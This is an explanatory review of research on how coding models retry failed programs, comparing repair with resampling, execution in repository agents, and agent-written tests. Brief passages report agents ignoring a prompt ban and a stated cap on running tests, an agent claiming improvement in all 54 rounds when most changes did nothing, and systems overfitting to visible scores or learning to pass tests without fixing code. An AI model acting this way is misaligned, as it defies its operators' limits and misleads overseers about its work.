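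Arimbur found that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling. However, the resampling totals seem to include all five samples for every exercise, even if the first one passed. For Qwen3 32B, five rounds of samples used 223,000 tokens, or about 45,000 a round, and repair used 102,000. A resampling loop that stopped at the first success would have resampled only about one exercise in eight after the first round, so it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

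### Four ways to retry

Verma's experiment tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 378 exercises of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model made one attempt at an exercise and then up to eight retries, all at the same temperature, stopping at the first success. The first row of the table shows the score before any retry, and the other rows show the percentage solved by the end.

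| What the model received on each retry | 1.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original request only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Also the failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

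The bare notice works like a placebo in a drug trial because it has the form of feedback but contains no information about the fault.

For the 1.5B model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt. Resampling, which asks the model again without showing it the failed program or test output, scored 18.3 points higher than a single attempt, 6.1 more than repair. At 7B, the differences between the methods were too small to separate from chance.

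Replacing the bare notice with real test output changed the score by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three model sizes, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test output came from the same tests that graded the programs, which should have favoured repair. Resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every size. At 1.5B it used 63,000, compared with 129,000 for repair with test output and 345,000 when the model also had to write a diagnosis.

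### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency of a model to stay close to an earlier attempt it can see. A model that sees `n // size + 1` might return the same line with an extra pair of brackets, whereas a fresh attempt might use a rounding function. In the experiment, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling.

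The small models scored worse because the prompt contained their own failed program, not because it was longer. When Verma lengthened the prompt by a similar amount with two solved exercises, the score did not measurably change. Asking for a diagnosis first cut the near-copies by roughly a third, which helps to explain why it was the best of the three repair conditions at 3B and 7B.

The larger Qwen models copied their own failed attempts about as much as the smaller ones did, but their scores dropped less as a result. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed attempt is a better starting point. Results from a second family, DeepSeek-Coder, fit this explanation. Its 1.3B model solved 20.1% of exercises on the first attempt and scored 13.8 points lower when shown its failed program than when resampling. Its 6.7B model solved 60.8% and lost 4.5 points, while Qwen's 7B model solved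 70.9% and lost 1.9. Across six model configurations, the correlation between first-attempt score and penalty was 0.96, though six configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

### Whether the content of the feedback helps

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested harder cases and found more value in test feedback. The study used 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier samples had failed. The three models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each method got four new tries, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed a larger set of tests that appeared in no prompt.

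| What the model received besides the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| The failed program and up to six test cases it failed | 26 |
| The failed test cases without the program | 15 |
| The failed program and general advice | 11 |
| The failed program alone | 8 |

The general advice was a placebo with the same layout and number of bullet points as the real test cases. The model solved 22 pairs only with the real cases and 7 only with the placebo, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that the model used the content of the feedback, although the difference went the other way in a separate sample of 60 pairs.

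Even so, showing the model the failed program with its test cases only matched resampling. The test cases made up for the harm of showing the program, but no condition did better than resampling. This is more striking because resampling had already failed eight times on every task selected. The model also solved fewer pairs with the test cases alone than with resampling. Anchoring on old code can't explain that, because the model didn't see the old code in that condition. İşcan hadn't planned a statistical test of that comparison, and the difference may be partly due to chance.

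Verma and İşcan disagree about whether real feedback beats a placebo. This may be because İşcan kept only tasks that ordinary sampling had failed to solve, or because İşcan showed several failed cases at once. Repair did not clearly beat resampling in either study.

### From small models to frontier models

None of these four studies compared repair with resampling on a current frontier model. The large penalties at 1.5B and 3B are a poor guide to how such a model would perform, because the penalty had nearly disappeared by 7B and frontier models make much better first attempts. But the penalty's disappearance shows only that repair stops doing harm. Arimbur's results for Llama 3.3 70B and Scout suggest a real benefit for stronger models, but those are the results affected by the temperature problem.

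The size of the task matters too. All four studies used short, self-contained programs, which take little work to rewrite from scratch. Suppose a larger change has ten parts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh attempt gets all ten right only 11% of the time, and five fresh attempts have a 43% chance of including a correct one. If a repair instead keeps the correct parts and retries only the faulty ones, with the same 80% chance for each, the chance that all ten are right is 66% after one repair and over 99% after four, which makes five attempts in total.

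This calculation favors repair because it assumes that the tests reveal which parts are faulty, that fixing one part never breaks another, and that the model's earlier mistakes don't bias its later attempts. It still shows why repair could do worse than starting again on ten-line exercises but better on long changes. An agent working in a whole repository also has to read a lot of code before its first edit, and a completely fresh start would discard what it learned.

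### Choosing between repair and a fresh start

A harness can also combine repairing with starting again. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes REx, an algorithm that decides after every failure which earlier program to repair, or whether to start again. Always repairing the program that passes the most tests can use up the whole budget on one that never gets fixed, while always starting again throws away programs that are nearly right.

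REx keeps two numbers for each program: *h*, the fraction of tests it passes, and *N*, the number of failed attempts to repair it. It then runs this loop:

```
for each program:   draw a number from Beta(1 + C*h, 1 + C*(1 - h) + N)
for a fresh start:  draw a number from Beta(1, 1 + N)
take the option with the highest draw and ask the model for a new program
if the new program passes every test:  stop
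otherwise:  add it to the pool, and add 1 to N for the chosen option
```

Beta(*a*, *b*) is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here it represents a guess about how likely the next repair is to succeed. The constant *C* controls how much weight the test results get. For a program, the average is (1 + *Ch*)/(2 + *C* + *N*), which rises with the share of tests passed, *h*, and falls with each failed repair, counted by *N*. REx picks options by random draws from these distributions, a method called Thompson sampling, so it occasionally tries one that looks poor.

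Suppose *C* = 10 and a model writes the page-count function from scratch as `n // size + 1`, which passes one of the two tests. The average guess for repairing it is 6/12, or 0.5. One fresh start has already failed, so the average for another is 1/3. REx is more likely to choose repair at first, but after six failed repairs of that program, the average for repairing it also falls to 1/3. If the first program had passed neither test, the average for repairing it would be 1/12, and REx would start again about 85% of the time.

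Tang and colleagues ran REx mainly with GPT-4. REx needed about half as many model calls as the best alternatives on competition problems from APPS, and between a fifth and a half as many on a set of software verification tasks. It didn't reduce the number of calls on the introductory APPS problems, and when many calls were allowed it usually solved only slightly more problems than the alternatives. Most of the alternatives were other ways of scheduling repairs, so the reduction in calls doesn't measure the value of repair over pure resampling.

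The fraction of tests passed is a crude guide to how much repair a program needs, because one program may fail half its tests because of a single small mistake and another because of several deeper faults. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict how many more steps a fix would take. The model reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a short description of each proposed edit, and the harness tries the most promising edit next. On programs known to be fixable, this system, CodeTriage, needed 11.5 revisions on average, compared with 14.6 for the best earlier method and 16.5 for choosing at random.

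CodeTriage's advantage over REx was smaller with eleven repair models it hadn't trained on. Within 16 tries, it solved 84.8% of problems, compared with 83.8% for REx. But removing the test output and diagnosis from what the small model could read raised the average number of revisions from 11.8 to 13.6. Test output therefore contains useful information about which repair to pursue, even though Verma's small models didn't measurably benefit from reading it.

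*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model in an ordinary repair loop already behaves roughly like Thompson sampling. The model's training data include many project histories in which failed attempts precede a working solution, so it may learn to weigh possible fixes based on what has failed. In the study's experiments, successive programs gradually converged but stayed varied. This conflicts with the near-copies Verma measured, although the study describes its own evidence as indirect. If the argument holds for strong models, they have less need for an outside algorithm that decides when to try a different approach.

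### Keeping a population of programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve goes further and keeps a large collection of programs, which it improves over thousands of model calls. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. A language model makes changes to some of the better programs, and a fixed piece of code runs each new version and gives it a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that amounts to this:

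```
pick a parent program and a few others from the database
show the model their code and scores, and ask for a diff to the parent
apply the diff to make a child program
run the child, score it, and store it in the database
```

The diffs are search-and-replace blocks like those in the previous section. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps different kinds of program, so that one early success doesn't dominate. The evaluator returns a score instead of a pass or a fail, so a program that is only slightly better can be kept and used as the starting point for the next improvement. This approach suits problems where a single attempt has almost no chance of success.

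In one case, AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program and improved its search for matrix multiplication methods through 15 successive changes. The search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the 49 needed by Strassen's method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google has since made the system generally available to its cloud customers, according to its engineer Tamulevičius. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems where a program can score the answers.

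Good final scores don't show that keeping a population of programs is an efficient way to search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, with 100 rounds of changes per run. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Typically, only four to six successive changes led from the starting program to the best final one, and most of the other attempts contributed nothing to it.

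Some of the improvement also appeared only in the scores that the systems could see. When the researchers graded solutions to competitive programming problems on private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved but its private rating fell by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606.

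Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. An evolutionary system that uses thousands of model calls therefore needs to be compared with a simpler method given an equal budget, just as a loop with five calls does.

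## What running the code adds when an agent works on a whole repository

An agent fixing a bug in a real project often has no test that settles whether its patch is right, unlike the models in most of the retry experiments. It can still build the project, run the existing tests and write new ones. Running code also takes longer than in those experiments, because a large project's tests can take minutes or even hours.

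### How a benchmark grades a patch

Most repository benchmarks are built from pull requests that a project has already merged. The benchmark's builders split each pull request into the reference fix and the new or updated tests that came with it, then run the project's tests before and after applying the fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check whether a patch does what the task asked. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and catch regressions. A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test of both kinds.

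In the page-count example, the 25-item test is fail-to-pass and the 20-item test is pass-to-pass. The diff with `n // size + 1` passes the first but fails the second, so it would get no credit.

The agent receives the repository in its old state, without the grading tests. The harness in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) deletes the project's later history so the agent can't look up the real fix. It adds the grading tests only after the agent has stopped, and it first restores any of those test files that the agent has edited.

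### One answer compared with a full agent run

*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 tasks from 30 projects that run on graphics processors. The median reference fix changes 80 lines in three files. More than half of the tasks involve at least two languages, typically Python with C++ or CUDA, Nvidia's language for graphics processors.

In the single-pass setting, the model receives the task and the full text of every program file the reference fix changed, and writes all its edits in one answer. In the agent setting, the model works in Codex CLI or OpenCode. It has to find the right files itself, but it can read anything in the repository, edit repeatedly, and build and run the code. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

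| Model | Single pass, with the right files | Agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 58.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.6 | 58.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.5 | 56.7 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.3 | 55.3 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.4 | 43.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 12.9 | 33.0 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.1 | 26.5 | 18.4 |

Every model tested both ways did better as an agent than in a single pass, even though it was given the right files for the single pass. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 25 points behind GPT-6 Astra in a single pass but only 3 points behind as an agent.

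The five newest models' single-pass patches compiled on every task, so their gains from working as agents came from fixing code that built but did the wrong thing. For the older models, feedback from compiler errors probably explains part of the gain. GPT-5.1-Codex's patches compiled on 31.6% of tasks in a single pass and 57.8% when it worked as an agent.

The agent setting also differs from the single pass in ways unrelated to running code. The agent can read the functions that call the code it is changing, which may be in files that the reference fix didn't change. It can also revise its edits many times, and the newest models wrote about 30,000 tokens per task as agents, compared with about 5,000 in a single pass. The table has no equal-budget control like the resampling baseline used for repair, so it can't show how much each difference contributes.

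The models also didn't all attempt the same tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues revised the benchmark after testing the older models, some of which were no longer available to run again. Those models' scores cover only the tasks kept in the revision, and the appendix doesn't give the number of tasks for each model. According to the appendix, the five newest models ran on the full general set of 378 tasks. Yet neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 378 or 417, so its two runs may not have covered the same tasks. These mismatches make small differences in the table unreliable but are unlikely to explain a gain of 31 points.

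### A loop for telecom software

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench 5G*, made a similar comparison on 210 bugs in open-source software for mobile networks. They tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash, both ways. It resolved none of the tasks in a single answer and 10% in a loop of up to five turns that gave it compiler errors and test failures.

Much of the model's difficulty was in writing the edit. When it gave a single answer, it diagnosed more than 90% of the bugs correctly, but only 34.3% of its patches could be applied. The loop raised that share to 57.1%.

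For 142 of the 210 tasks, the tests search the source code for an expected piece of text, such as `GNbId != nil`, instead of running the faulty function, which would need live network connections. They can therefore reject a correct fix that is worded differently. When such a test fails, the agent learns only that some text is missing, not how the program behaves. The projects also had almost no tests of their own, so the test failures in the loop may have come from the grading tests. The result shows that feedback can help a weak model get its edits into the files, but it is poor evidence that running the program helps.

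### The same agent with and without execution

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only how freely it could run code. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. Three agents attempted each task under each of five rules, for 3,000 runs in total. Under the strictest rule, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left out the packages the project needed to run. The agent could still search, read and edit files over many steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved under this rule and with unrestricted execution.

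| Agent | Tasks | No execution | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| | Verified | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, had an average success rate 1.25 percentage points higher with execution than without it. Out of 400 pairs of runs, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

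That doesn't establish that execution is useless. A rough 95% interval, treating the 400 pairs as independent, runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.2. Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether the two conditions were within five points of each other, and could confirm it for only one of the six rows.

Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban. Per task, it tried to run tests about 0.8 times and got a usable pass or fail less than 0.4 times, compared with about five times when unrestricted. The researchers then blocked the test commands in the tool itself and repeated the Verified tasks. Claude Code resolved 63% of them, four percentage points below its unrestricted score.

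The intermediate rules are harder to interpret because the agents didn't follow them. With a stated cap of one test run, Claude Code tried more than six per task. OpenCode did best under this rule, resolving 14% of the Lite tasks and 17% of the Verified tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that a cap prevents test output from filling a small model's limited context. But OpenCode tried 11 to 13 test runs per task under the cap, about as many as without it, so something else in the prompt may have helped.

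### Why execution changed so few results

With execution available, Claude Code made only one edit on 54% of tasks and Codex on 60.5%. When that edit was already correct, running a test afterwards could only confirm it.

Running code also did little to help the commercial agents find the faulty file. On tasks they resolved both with and without execution, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. Of the 164 times Claude Code ran code before its first edit on those tasks, only 80 produced output that pointed to the bug's location. Most of the others failed because of environment problems or printed generic messages.

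A score above 95% leaves little room for improvement, and finding the right file is easier than finding the right function. *IssueExec* (2026) describes a tool that finds the tests related to a bug report and traces which functions they call. Removing the traces lowered its accuracy score by about nine points for both files and functions. This drop shows that running code can help locate a bug, though a general agent might lose a different amount because this tool was designed around tests.

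### Failed patches that passed the agent's own checks

When the agents failed a task, at least one of their own test runs had usually succeeded, which was some reason to think the task was solved. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. Among those where the agent ran tests after its first edit, at least one run succeeded in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. The paper gives inconsistent totals for these failed tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

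One successful test run during an attempt is a weak standard, because the agent may have run an unrelated test or changed the code again afterwards. The figures therefore don't mean that 81% or 100% of the final patches passed a full set of the agent's checks. Even so, a passing check did little to distinguish the correct patches from the wrong ones.

OpenCode's small model failed earlier in the process. It ran a test after editing on only about half of the tasks it failed, and at least one run succeeded on only 11% of those.

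An agent's assessment of its own work can be even less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which the agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds of changes, but 56% of the measured changes had no effect or made things worse. When the agent's verdict decided what to keep, the system accepted every change and ended 19% below its best result. This supports having the harness run the checks, even where the results don't help the agent write a better patch. According to the review, though, the two studies it cites in favour of such checks don't provide a controlled estimate of the benefit.

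### What execution costs

On SWE-GPU-Bench, the five newest models used an average of 3 million tokens per task as agents and 47,000 in a single pass, a 64-fold difference. About 99% of the agents' tokens were input, mostly the same conversation sent again at each step. An agent run took 21 minutes on average, including grading, compared with 6 minutes for a single pass. The agent figures cover exploring the repository as well as running code.

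Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of code execution on token use and time. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified. Its average time fell from 17 minutes to 9 on Lite and from 21 to about 10 on Verified.

Codex saved much less. On Lite, its token use fell by 14% and its time by 8%; on Verified, its token use fell by 1% and its time didn't fall. When unrestricted, it tried only about three test runs per task, compared with Claude Code's nine, and its other work used far more tokens. The savings of 56% to 62% are therefore specific to one agent and shouldn't be generalized to others.

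The choice of tools affects the cost too. Yang, Yu and Desell replaced the usual tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool for running code. Pass rates stayed within three percentage points, but costs ranged from 25% below the cheapest alternative to 14% above it, depending on the agent and the type of task. The 14% increase could be due to chance.

Running a project's tests also takes work that token counts leave out, because someone has to maintain an environment with the right language version and packages. A company that uses agents on hundreds of repositories needs an environment for each.

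### Why the two comparisons disagree

Lin and colleagues measured a gain of about one point, while SWE-GPU-Bench shows gains of 9 to 31 points for the newest models. Both results can be right because they measure different things. An agent that can't run tests can still search the repository, read related code and revise its edits. If those abilities produce most of the gain on SWE-GPU-Bench, most of it would remain without execution. Running the same tasks with execution banned would show how much remains.

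The languages differ as well. SWE-bench consists of Python projects, where a call with the wrong type of argument may cause no error until it runs. A C++ compiler rejects many such mistakes in all the code it builds, including lines that no test reaches, so building is a useful check even when the tests are poor. But compiler checks can't explain the newest models' gains on SWE-GPU-Bench, because those models' single-pass patches already compiled.

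Some evidence comes from Rust, another compiled language. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested RustForger, an agent that reproduces bugs in a separate workspace and can trace what the program does as it runs. On 200 tasks, the separate workspace added an average of 3.0 resolved tasks and tracing added another 5.3, for a combined gain of about four percentage points. The simplest version could already run code, so these gains reflect better tools for running it. They suggest a moderate benefit, closer to Lin's result than to the largest gains on SWE-GPU-Bench.

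The size of the tasks may matter more. In 62 of the 100 Verified tasks in Lin's experiment, the reference fix changed only one place in the code. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) notes that single-file tasks dominate the full benchmark. On SWE-GPU-Bench tasks where the fix changed one or two files, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 24.6% in a single pass and 37.5% as an agent. Where the fix changed five or more files, its score more than quadrupled, from 4.8% to 21.4%.

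Lin and colleagues checked whether running code helped more on larger fixes and found no sign that it did. But only 13 of their Verified tasks involved changes in four or more places, too few to establish a trend in either direction. Claude Code resolved six of these without execution and three with it.

The models may also have been trained on SWE-bench's problems and fixes, and a model that has memorized a fix doesn't need to run anything. Lin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the patches from the two conditions. Only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical, so the agents weren't simply reproducing the same text. But a model can still have memorized the cause of a bug and write the fix differently each time.

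Their other check was to include Qwen2.5-Coder, whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This check is weaker than it sounds because Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, whose bug reports and fixes were public before that release. SWE-GPU-Bench also uses public pull requests and didn't measure how many of them the models had seen.

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement. Lin's commercial agents used models from 2025, and the newer models on SWE-GPU-Bench show larger gains. But among OpenAI's recent models, the gain fell from 18 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 with GPT-6 Astra, because the single-pass score rose by almost 11 points and the agent score by less than 2.

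The most likely explanations seem to be the differences in task size and in what the agents could do besides running code. A strong model can usually work out what the code in a small Python fix will do by reading it, but that becomes harder when a change affects several files and languages.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

Agents often write new tests when the existing ones don't cover the bug. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models did this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All six ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the method to the model.

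| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote test files but scored within three points of the best model. The two models that wrote them most often were among the weakest. The comparison doesn't show that writing tests is harmful, since the models differ in many other ways.

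The agents largely used these files to find out what the code did, and many of the files were not tests in the usual sense. An assertion such as `assert page_count(20, 10) == 2` compares a result with an expected answer and fails if they differ. A line such as `print(page_count(20, 10))` only displays the result, and the model has to judge whether it is right. On the tasks it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task. Print statements outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough files to compare.

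To test whether these files affected the outcome, the researchers changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file and told two others to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Resolved before, out of 500 | Resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
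| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The instruction led GPT-5.2 to write test files on another 93% of tasks. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed, but no longer solved 27 others. Because each condition was run only once, these changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

None of the four changes in the number of resolved tasks is statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points in the share of tasks Kimi resolves. Agents told to write no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line, so the experiment measures the value of new test files rather than of testing in general.

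Tests seem to help more when the agent works out the right answer before writing them. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes an agent that reasons through the inputs and expected outputs first. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, removing this step lowered the resolve rate from 68% to 61%, although the agent still wrote and ran tests.

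### Separating the test writer from the repairer

An agent that misunderstands the task can write a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only with an empty list. If the agent doesn't think of that case, neither its fix nor its test covers it, and the test passes. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the same case again.

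ExecCritic gives the two jobs to separate agents:

```
test agent:    write a test from the bug report and the old code
harness:       accept the test only if it fails on the old code
repair agent:  write a patch
loop, up to 5 revisions:
    run the test on the patch
    if it passes:  submit the patch
    otherwise:     show the output to the repair agent, which revises or submits
```

The test agent never sees the patch, and the repair agent can't change the test. If the test agent can't produce a test that fails on the old code, the harness submits the original patch.

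In one case from Django, a Python framework for websites, the program was supposed to check the type of a value called `real_apps`. The repair agent's patch ran the check only if the value was non-empty, so an empty list was not checked. The separate test used an empty list and failed. The agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

The source of the extra tests determined whether they helped. The repair agent used the open model Qwen3.5-35B and could already run checks of its own choice. The table gives the agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified with extra tests from different sources.

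| Source of the extra test | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| A hidden grading test | 69.4% |

Qwen's tests made the results worse. Qwen wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix in only 22.2% of tasks, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with a wrong expectation can reject a correct patch, which the repair agent may then break, or approve a wrong one, which the harness submits immediately.

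In the earlier experiments with small models, real error messages often did little better than a placebo. Here the loop stayed the same and only the quality of the test changed, yet the results with Qwen's tests and GPT-5.6 Sol's differed by eight points. Accurate feedback can therefore improve a repair. The comparison with no extra test is weaker evidence for this, because the loop also gives the agent more chances to revise.

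GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests also helped it, raising its score from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from a hidden grading test raised the Pro score to 73.4%, so the model could have fixed more of its failures. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated set of tests covers too little of what a Pro task requires. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for Verified.

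Training can improve a model that writes weak tests. It raised Qwen's share of good tests from 22.2% to 62.2%. Together with a separately trained repair agent, the trained Qwen resolved 72.6% of Verified tasks, 11.4 points more than the original agent. The trained repair agent resolved 68.3% without any extra tests, so most of the increase came from better patches. The tests added the other 4.3 points but required extra steps to write them and revise the code.

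### Tests as hints and as requirements

Even a good test writer makes mistakes, so it matters how far a generated test is trusted. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* with FixAudit, a system that trains one seven-billion-parameter model for two roles. The Auditor reads a program and proposes an input that should break it, along with the correct output. The Fixer then revises the program.

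The researchers checked the Auditor's tests against known solutions where these were available. The expected output was wrong in 24% of 1,039 tests for problems from APPS and in 29% of 541 tests for CodeContests, another collection of competition problems. A Fixer that always changed programs to pass the tests would break any correct program that was given one of these faulty tests.

FixAudit therefore treats the generated test as a hint. During training, the Fixer's reward depends on hidden tests that are known to be correct, so it can learn to ignore a generated test that is wrong. Trained this way, it solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks. Requiring it to pass the generated test during training lowered the average to 31.1%. The experiments used short competition problems and a small model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to agents working on repositories.

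FixAudit also did better when the Auditor could read the program it was testing. Without the code, the average fell to 30.0%. ExecCritic, by contrast, hides the patch from the test writer so that the repair agent's mistakes don't influence the test. The two designs only partly conflict, because training rewards FixAudit's Auditor for finding a fault in the program, whereas an agent that tests its own patch can stop as soon as the test passes. Tao and colleagues didn't report a version of ExecCritic in which the test writer could see the patch.

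## When passing the tests does not mean the code is correct

If a loop stops when its code passes the tests, and those tests sometimes accept wrong code, each extra attempt adds a chance of accepting a wrong program as well as a chance of producing a correct one. On hard tasks, the loop can be more likely to accept a wrong program than to produce a correct one.

### More attempts against an imperfect test

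Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, and *f* the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests anyway. Suppose that right attempts always pass and that attempts are independent. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

```
right and accepted:   p
wrong but accepted:   (1 - p) * f
rejected:             r = (1 - p) * (1 - f)
```

The loop reaches attempt *i* only if the tests rejected all the earlier ones, which has probability *r* multiplied by itself *i* − 1 times. Adding up the first *k* attempts gives

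```
right after k tries:               p * (1 - r^k) / (1 - r)
wrong but accepted after k tries:  (1 - p) * f * (1 - r^k) / (1 - r)
```

The table uses assumed values, with *f* = 0.1 throughout. They illustrate the formula and don't describe any particular model.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Tries | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
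| 0.4 | 5 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 8% | 39% | 53% |

With perfect tests, five tries at *p* = 0.4 would produce correct code 92% of the time. The imperfect tests lower this to 83% because the loop stops when wrong code passes, before a later attempt can succeed. On the hard task, the loop reports success 47% of the time, and about five out of six of those reports are wrong.

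The share of accepted programs that are correct is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which is 87% for the easier task and 17% for the hard one. This share doesn't depend on the number of tries *k*, so more tries make the loop more likely to accept a program, but don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that imperfect tests therefore limit accuracy, however many tries are allowed. With the values above, a model that is right 40% of the time can't exceed 87% accuracy by retrying, so it will always do worse than a model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

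Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when false acceptances carry a penalty. The formula shows why this happens when a workload mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of 100 tasks have *p* = 0.4 and half have *p* = 0.02. The first attempt produces 21 right programs and about 8 false acceptances. The loop soon finishes most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, and the fifth attempt adds 2.3 right programs and 3.2 false acceptances. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after three or four attempts.

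Real attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If every attempt at a task produced the same program, five tries would give the same result as one, which on the hard task is 2% right and 10% wrong but accepted. Partly correlated attempts fall between this case and full independence, so correlation reduces both the benefit and the harm of retrying.

Correlated mistakes cause a different problem for tools that choose a patch by majority vote, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the candidate patches share. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task that involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark's tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches from leading agents passed even though they left out the conversion.

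Showing the model its test failures can also raise *f*, because the model may learn to pass the tests without fixing the code. If *f* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 on the hard task, the share of accepted programs that are correct would fall from 17% to 6%.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

To estimate how often wrong patches pass benchmark tests, researchers have added tests and graded the same patches again. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran the projects' other existing tests too, and 7.8% of the previously passing patches from three tools failed.

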